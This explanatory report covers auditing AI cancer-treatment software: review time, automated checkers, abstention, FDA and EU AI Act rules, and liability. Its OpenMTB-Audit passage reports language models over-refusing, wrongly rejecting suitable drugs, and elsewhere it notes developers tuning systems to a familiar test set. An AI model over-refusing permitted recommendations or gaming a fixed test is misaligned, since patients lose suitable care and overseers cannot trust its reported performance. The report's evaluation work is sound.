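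Showing that a system is bad takes much less time than showing that it is good. If 10% of its plans contained a serious error, the reviewer would find the first one after an average of ten cases, or about 16 hours. A hospital should therefore review a few dozen cases before it commits to a full audit.

A clean audit could also miss a weakness in one group of patients. If the 300 cases were split evenly among six types of cancer, each type would have only 50, and the upper limit for each would be 6%. Having two reviewers check each case would make the verdicts more reliable but double the reviewing time.

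Audits take much less time when another program can supply the right answers. Keikes and colleagues used Oncoguide to test Watson on their 190 invented patients. At their practiced speed of 1.5 minutes per case, entering all of them would take about five hours. But the cases covered only one decision, and even then the researchers kept three of the 14 relevant facts the same in every case. This kind of test is good at finding where a system departs from a guideline, but it cannot estimate how often real patients would get bad advice, because it counts rare combinations of facts as much as common ones. It also cannot judge cases that the guideline leaves open.

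### Why the audit has to be repeated

An audit applies only to the version of the system that the reviewer tested. A change to the language model, the instructions or the search tools can alter the advice.

A guideline update can make an old audit misleading even if the software stays the same, because advice that the reviewer correctly approved in January may be out of date by June. The NCCN updated each of its guidelines almost three times, on average, in 2024. Changes in access to drugs can also make an audit misleading. For example, an audit done before South Korea's national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs would not have shown how well Watson's advice suited patients there afterward.

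Updates can come faster than a hospital can audit them. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* lists Watson versions from 17.3 to 17.11 within a single study, with updates every one to two months. At a hospital that treats 2,000 cancer patients a year, fully checking every patient's recommendation would take 3,150 hours. Auditing 300 cases after each update would take about 2,800 hours a year if updates came every two months, slightly less than checking every patient, and nearly 5,700 hours if they came monthly.

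Hospitals could shorten later reviews by keeping the cases from the first audit and running each new version of the system on them. If the recommended treatments changed in only 30 of the 300 cases, a specialist could review those 30 in about 47 hours. The specialist would also have to recheck any unchanged answers that a guideline update affected. This works only if the hospital can reliably tell changes in treatment from changes in wording. The hospital also needs to add some new cases each time, because developers may improve a system on a familiar test without improving it for other patients.

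Several hospitals could share the work if they used the same version of the system. Ten hospitals could each review 30 cases, if they agreed on what counts as a serious error. Each hospital would still need a smaller local check, because records, available drugs and guidelines may differ between hospitals.

### Quoted passages and graded review

Developers could make each plan quicker to check by attaching the exact passage that supports each claim. In the Brazilian study, this might have helped the reviewer with the 14 errors that involved sources and with many of the wrong or incomplete reasons. It would have done little for the 12 missing recommendations, because there would be no claim to attach a passage to. The study did not record how long each kind of claim took to check, so nobody can use its data to calculate how much time this would save. Even if quotations halved the time, the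 average plan would still take 47 minutes to check. A doctor who stopped at a genuine quotation could also miss an error in a part of the claim that the quotation did not cover.

Another option is to check risky statements more carefully than harmless ones, as the brain tumor system built by Liu and colleagues does. A descriptive statement needs supporting evidence, and a diagnostic statement must also have no unresolved contradiction. Before the system releases a treatment recommendation, it must find current guideline support, all the facts the guideline requires and a plan for monitoring the patient.

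The paper reports that these rules lowered the rate of harmful recommendations by 7.8 percentage points and raised the rate of wrongly withheld recommendations by 4.3 points. Both numbers are unreliable because the paper's results are inconsistent, but any such rule involves a trade-off between these two errors. Liu and colleagues measured the system's running time (about 22 seconds per case) but not how long a clinician needed to check its output.

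Hospitals could also grade whole cases. Wu and colleagues list sorting routine cases among the reported benefits of decision software. If 80% of cases were routine and needed a 10-minute check, and the rest needed 95 minutes, the average would fall to 27 minutes. That saving depends on sorting the cases correctly, and a case can look routine because an important fact is missing from the record. Averaged over all models and set-ups, the breast cancer scores were highest for stage I (0.545) and lowest for stage III (0.441), which gives some guidance on where to look harder.

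### Automated checkers

A second program could check the advice before a doctor sees it. The Brazilian researchers had already included a fact-checking agent in the set-up that the oncologist reviewed, so the 75 errors remained after an automated check. The agent could search the literature but had no access to the other agents' findings or reasoning. The researchers suggest that it might do better with that information.

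*OpenMTB-Audit* tests automated checkers more directly. Researchers from Stanford University and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute wrote 500 synthetic cases of non-small cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer, each with a proposed drug. The drug was appropriate in 200 cases, and the researchers planted one of five problems in each of the other 300. The checker had to label each proposal as supported, partially supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information.

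"Partially supported" meant that the drug matched the tumor's genetic change but an oncologist should review the choice, usually because the patient was very frail or had already had many treatments. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with four sets of instructions each, and compared them with their own checker, which follows fixed rules and uses no language model. The table shows how often the checkers gave the correct label, with the lowest and highest results for the eight combinations of language model and instructions.

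| Planted problem | Correct label | Language models | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug does not match the genetic change | Unsupported | 90–100% | 100% |
| Drug has support only in another cancer | Unsupported | 97–100% | 100% |
| Genetic change does not justify treatment | Unsupported | 92–100% | 100% |
| Essential facts missing | Insufficient information | 0–58% | 87% |
| Right drug, but patient needs review | Partially supported | 0–17% | 93% |

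The language models were good at spotting a wrong drug but very poor at recognizing a reasonable drug that needed a second look. They mislabeled 83.3% to 100% of the partially supported cases, which the researchers call over-refusal. That term fits only some of the errors, because the most accurate language-model version labeled 29 of these 60 cases as unsupported and the other 31 as fully supported. The first error could deprive a patient of a suitable drug or waste a doctor's time, but the second would let a risky recommendation through without a warning.

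An overall score can hide this weakness. The researchers combined several measures into a safety score out of 100. That version of the language model scored 90.1 and the rule-based checker scored 92.4, even though the language model labeled none of the partially supported cases correctly.

The rule-based checker mislabeled only 6.7% of the partially supported cases and was right in 91.2% of all cases, compared with 46% to 74% for the language models. It had an advantage because its developers also wrote the test and used the same evidence database for both. When they removed five of the 15 genetic profiles from the checker's database, its accuracy on the 165 affected cases fell to 47.9%. It mostly returned a response that it lacked information, which is safer than guessing but leaves the work to a doctor. The language models were from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

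The time a checker saves depends on how often it flags correct recommendations. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and a checker flags 95% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Doctors would review about 28 recommendations, which would take 43 hours at the measured pace, compared with 158 hours for all 100. If the checker flagged 80% of the right ones, the review would take 128 hours. In the lung cancer test, the rule-based checker failed to label 16% of the fully supported recommendations as supported, and the most accurate language-model version failed to label 25%.

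Specialists may not agree on what a checker should flag. Two oncologists independently labeled 50 of the lung cancer cases, including 30 that the researchers had picked because the AI systems disagreed about them. One oncologist matched the intended label every time, and the other matched it in 34 cases. They agreed on 19 of the 20 unsupported drugs. But the second oncologist matched only one of the ten "insufficient information" labels, often because he or she thought the genetic evidence was enough to go ahead without knowing the patient's fitness or earlier treatment. For this oncologist, a checker that followed the rules perfectly would have raised many unnecessary alarms. Reviewers in an audit would face the same disagreement when deciding which errors were serious.

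### Letting the system abstain

A system can also save checking time by giving no recommendation when it lacks the facts or evidence. The doctor then decides without advice. If that takes 20 minutes, it is much quicker than verifying a long plan that may be wrong.

Wu and colleagues describe a study of Oncoguide in which researchers had to exclude 16.6% of cases because the records were incomplete. The reviewers recommend that hospitals agree on a minimum set of facts to enter for every patient. Software could check for those facts before writing a plan and request a missing biomarker result, so that a doctor wouldn't have to check an incomplete plan and then redo it.

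Deciding when to abstain is harder once the basic facts are available. In the lung cancer test, the checkers also had to say which cases to refer to an oncologist. For these referrals, the most accurate language-model version had an F1 score of 0.884, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary referrals. The rule-based checker scored only 0.688, although it was much better at labeling the recommendations.

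## What do regulators require a clinician to be able to check?

US law lets some decision-support software reach clinicians without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), partly because the clinician is supposed to be able to check the advice. European law has no such exemption, but it also relies on people to catch a system's mistakes.

### The US exemption

Software intended to help doctors choose a treatment is normally a medical device in the United States, and the FDA can require evidence about it before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 exempts software that meets all four of these conditions:

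1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
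4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails a condition can still go on sale, but as a device. Artera's prostate cancer test fails the first condition because it analyzes biopsy images. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that reads a gene sequencer's variant file and recommends drugs is also a device. But a program can be exempt if a doctor types in the result of an FDA-authorized EGFR test and the program lists the approved lung cancer drugs that go with that test.

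The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible. A developer can meet it even if busy doctors seldom review anything.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on these conditions in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, one of whom now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added requirements not in the law. The FDA issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. It still listed that version as final in September.

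The largest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA treated any program that returned one specific recommendation, or a risk score for a disease, as a device. It still holds that a single specific output fails the third condition, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that this leaves the FDA free to change its mind later. The two lawyers, who advise companies on FDA rules, also note that the agency did not seek public comment, and question whether it put innovation ahead of patient safety.

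The FDA also moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA staff, explains that urgent decisions still count against a program because a doctor has too little time to review the advice.

### What developers should disclose

To help developers meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that they state who should use the software, for which patients, and what facts it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on, how it performed in clinical studies, and for which groups of patients, if any, it is untested or unreliable. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected ones. These recommendations are not binding, so developers can choose another approach that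 makes independent review possible.

The 2022 version contained a similar list, but the new one gives developers more freedom to summarize. They should put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies that want to protect trade secrets. Summaries could also help doctors, few of whom would read a long technical file, but a short summary can leave out the weakness that matters for a particular patient.

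One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by analyzing results in a database of clinical studies. It is exempt if it:

- explains how its developers selected the studies and what the ranking is based on
- provides the full study reports, with a brief summary of each study's strength
- identifies the studies that best match the patient's diagnosis and demographics
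- shows the warnings and contraindications from the drug labels.

A similar program for depression is a device because it doesn't provide the full reports, identify the best-matching studies or show the warnings. A third program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It is a device because doctors cannot see which facts it used, which variables mattered most, or whether its developers tested it on separate data.

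With disclosure like this, users of Watson for Oncology could have learned that its advice came from the preferences of a few doctors, and the warning about bleeding would have appeared next to bevacizumab.

### A guideline decision tree

A program like Oncoguide fits the exemption well. It uses facts a doctor has entered, and its developers can show the guideline, its date and the branch that applies to the patient. The FDA gives a similar example for kidney failure, in which the program shows how the patient's facts match the guideline's criteria.

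The number of acceptable options affects whether the tree can give a single answer. If the invented breast cancer patient had a recurrence score of 20, the National Cancer Institute's summary would list chemotherapy as not indicated, so a program that gave only that answer could qualify for the new enforcement policy. For a woman with the same score and no cancer in her lymph nodes, the summary describes the decision as complex. A program that picked one option for her would probably be a device, but one that listed both options could be exempt.

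A doctor can realistically do this review, because she can follow one branch of the guideline and compare it with the patient's record. She would still depend on the guideline's writers for the evidence supporting that branch.

### A risk model with feature attributions

The risk model for the invented patient is harder to classify. It does not use images, and ten-year recurrence is not an emergency. The FDA's new examples include risk scores for heart disease and for death after a lung transplant, so the agency might not regulate this one either. But none of the examples estimates the benefit of a cancer treatment. If the software turned the 4-point benefit into an instruction to give chemotherapy, it would probably be a device, since many patients could reasonably choose either option.

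A chart of feature attributions would supply the key variables that the mammogram program lacked. If the developer also described the training data and reported good validation results, the model would formally meet the fourth condition.

A model could pass in the same way even if confounding by indication had distorted its estimate of the benefit. A careful doctor might become suspicious on reading that the data came from ordinary hospital records, but she could not work out how large the error was without the individual records and the treating doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing each treatment.

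### A language model with citations

The FDA guidance mentions AI only in passing, and none of its examples names a language model. A program that searches guidelines and returns a ranked list of treatments with links resembles the guidance's chemotherapy example. A program that writes a single plan could benefit from the enforcement policy only if no other plan was clinically appropriate.

The second condition may be a larger obstacle. The FDA wants the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources. Faruq and Deoras say that a program that drafts radiology reports fails this condition if it bases a diagnosis on information nobody can trace to such sources. A language model draws on what it learned in training even when it also searches a guideline, and the FDA's guidance doesn't settle whether that is acceptable.

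Citations also make it easy for software to appear to meet the fourth condition. A doctor can open every link and check whether the treatment has support, but the links may not show how the software chose it.

### Time for the review

In the chemotherapy example, the FDA assumes that the doctor has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. The agency excludes urgent decisions, such as those about strokes, but sets no minimum time for ordinary ones. Few cancer treatment decisions are that urgent, but the full check in the Brazilian study took far longer than a tumor board or an ordinary appointment allows.

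The FDA recognizes that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. Most of the myeloma physicians followed a model that contradicted a trial, even though they faced no emergency. The FDA's guidance says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the advice. Requiring such a test, with errors planted in the advice, would show whether the review works in practice.

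A good argument for exempting simple tools is that doctors have always used textbooks and guidelines without FDA authorization, and a program that finds the right page faster adds little risk. The argument is weaker for a system if checking its advice takes longer than making the decision. If such a system is exempt, no regulator has checked its accuracy, and the doctor who is supposed to check it lacks the time.

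### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. Software that applies a guideline's decision tree to a patient's data would generally count as a device too, although it may fall outside the AI Act if people wrote all its rules.

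The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. These duties apply to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and ignore or override its output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

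The word "support" gives a doctor some basis for asking for time to check, but the Act doesn't say how much time. It also doesn't always require developers to show which facts led to a recommendation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI, but only for systems on a separate list in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A cancer patient would not usually have this right for treatment software that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

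A general chatbot is not a medical device if its developer does not intend it for medical use. A hospital that sets one up to recommend cancer treatments could take on the developer's duties under Article 25, because it has given the system a new, high-risk purpose.

### Which date applies

The high-risk duties will apply to AI medical devices from August 2, 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the deadline from August 2, 2027, for a group of products that FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists as including medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, also give the 2028 date for AI in regulated products. The duties apply to the uses in Annex III earlier, from December 2, 2027.

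The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national supervisors that were not ready. It also softens a duty already in force, which required organizations to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. Organizations must now take measures to support that understanding.

Systems on sale before August 2028 are exempt from most of the duties unless their design changes significantly afterward. Replacing the language model inside a product could well count as such a change.

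Until then, only device law applies. Afterward, developers will probably have to follow both device law and the AI Act, because medical devices did not get the exemption that machinery did, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. The European Commission can waive AI Act duties where device law protects patients equally well. It has also proposed making device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

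### What ASCO and ESMO advise

In its 2024 *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) says that AI tools should be transparent throughout their use, and that patients and clinicians should know when AI plays a part in a decision. ASCO also says that developers should take responsibility for their models, and that institutions should adopt policies that protect clinicians' and patients' freedom to decide.

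The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published more specific guidance on language models, known as ELCAP, in 2025. It distinguishes between tools for patients, tools for clinicians and background hospital systems. For clinicians' tools, it calls for formal validation, openness about limitations and explicit human accountability for decisions. Under the guidance, hospitals should test background systems before use, monitor them, and validate them again when processes or data sources change.

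Both societies leave the final decision to people. Hospitals still have to decide how much of each recommendation a doctor must verify and how to make time for the checking.

### Liability

Doctors remain responsible for the treatment they choose, whether they follow the software or override it. In US malpractice cases, courts generally ask whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a competent colleague would have done. A doctor can therefore be found negligent even after following the software's recommendation, and overriding it is not negligent in itself.

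In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that doctors are safest from liability if they use AI to confirm standard care. That discourages doctors from following unusual advice even when it is right, and those are the cases where a system better than its users would help most. The standard of care could change if most oncologists came to use a reliable system, and ignoring it might then become harder to defend.

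In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested how jurors might judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. They gave 2,000 US adults a story about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favorably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it, but they did not judge the doctor more favorably for rejecting advice to give nonstandard care. The participants were responding to short invented cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury discussion.

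In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed US court decisions on injuries involving software and found few that concerned AI in health care. With so few cases, it is still unsettled how courts would divide the blame among a doctor who missed an error, the hospital that allowed too little time to look for it, and the developer who used the label to tell the doctor to review the advice.

A new EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so injured patients can seek compensation from the developer for a defect without proving negligence. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, and national law still determines when a doctor is negligent.
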